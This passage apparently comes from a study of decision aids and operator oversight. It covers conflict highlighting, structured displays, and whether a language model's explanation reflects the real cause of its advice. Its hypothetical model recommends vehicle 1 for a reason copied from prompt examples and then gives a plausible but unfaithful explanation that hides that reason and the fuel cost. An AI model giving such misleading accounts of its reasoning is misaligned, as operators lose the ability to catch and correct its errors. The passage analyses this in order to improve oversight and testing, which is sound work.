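| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, people also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. They could see that the resolving aid had not acted when a highlighted pair stayed on converging paths. But when the highlighting failed as well, people did worse than if they had never had it, probably because they had come to look for conflicts only where the screen marked them.

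The highlighting showed a possible conflict, not a link between a goal and its means, but explicit means-ends links also work by drawing attention to particular items. If the software at Delft had paired some aircraft with the wrong zones, people who relied on the links might have done worse than those who matched zones to aircraft by eye.

### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the advice

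The Recommender's charts could expose an error because the researchers had made the charts match the advice. When the program failed to account for the rain, the rain was missing from the chart. A language model's explanation of its answer has no such guarantee. It may be plausible and true in every sentence without describing what led to the answer.

Suppose such a model recommends vehicle 1 for a mission in which fuel use counts for 80 per cent of the decision. It does so only because the examples in its instructions used that vehicle. In its explanation, it writes that vehicle 1 will arrive sooner and is harder to discover. Both statements are true, but vehicle 1 uses far more fuel, so the advice is wrong. A reader who checks the explanation sentence by sentence will find no mistake.

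Omissions are easier to see in a structured layout than in plain text, where nothing marks the place of a missing sentence. If the screen has a fixed place for each criterion, the space for fuel will either be empty or contain a figure that the operator can compare with the map. But the layout has to come from an analysis of the work, because a model that generates the headings as well as the contents can leave out fuel altogether.

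As with the naval planner, an operator can reject this recommendation by checking it against the facts of the work. But correcting the model requires knowing its real reason, which an unfaithful explanation hides. Someone who believes the model just failed to account for fuel might add a reminder to the instructions, and the model could still favour vehicle 1.

An unfaithful explanation can also leave people worse off than no explanation. Suppose that operators catch 60 per cent of wrong advice when they see no reasoning. They catch 80 per cent when the displayed reasoning contains a visible mistake, but only 40 per cent when it looks sound, because it reassures them. If a share q of the errors leaves a visible mistake, operators will catch

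80q + 40(1 − q) per cent

of the wrong advice. This exceeds 60 per cent only when q is more than a half. In the vehicle experiments, every wrong recommendation came with a visible mistake, so q was 1. Those results may therefore overstate how much operators would gain from a system whose explanations are less closely tied to its answers.

Developers can partly test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the facts it mentions. If the explanation for choosing vehicle 1 is rain on the other route, they can remove the rain and run the model again. A different answer shows that the rain mattered, but the same answer could mean that a second condition was sufficient by itself, and developers would have to remove both to find out. Testing every combination of three conditions takes eight runs, but ten conditions would take 1,024, and more if the answers vary between runs. Developers could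 do some of this testing before people start using the system, but an operator with 25 seconds to answer could not, and would have to check the recommendation against the map.
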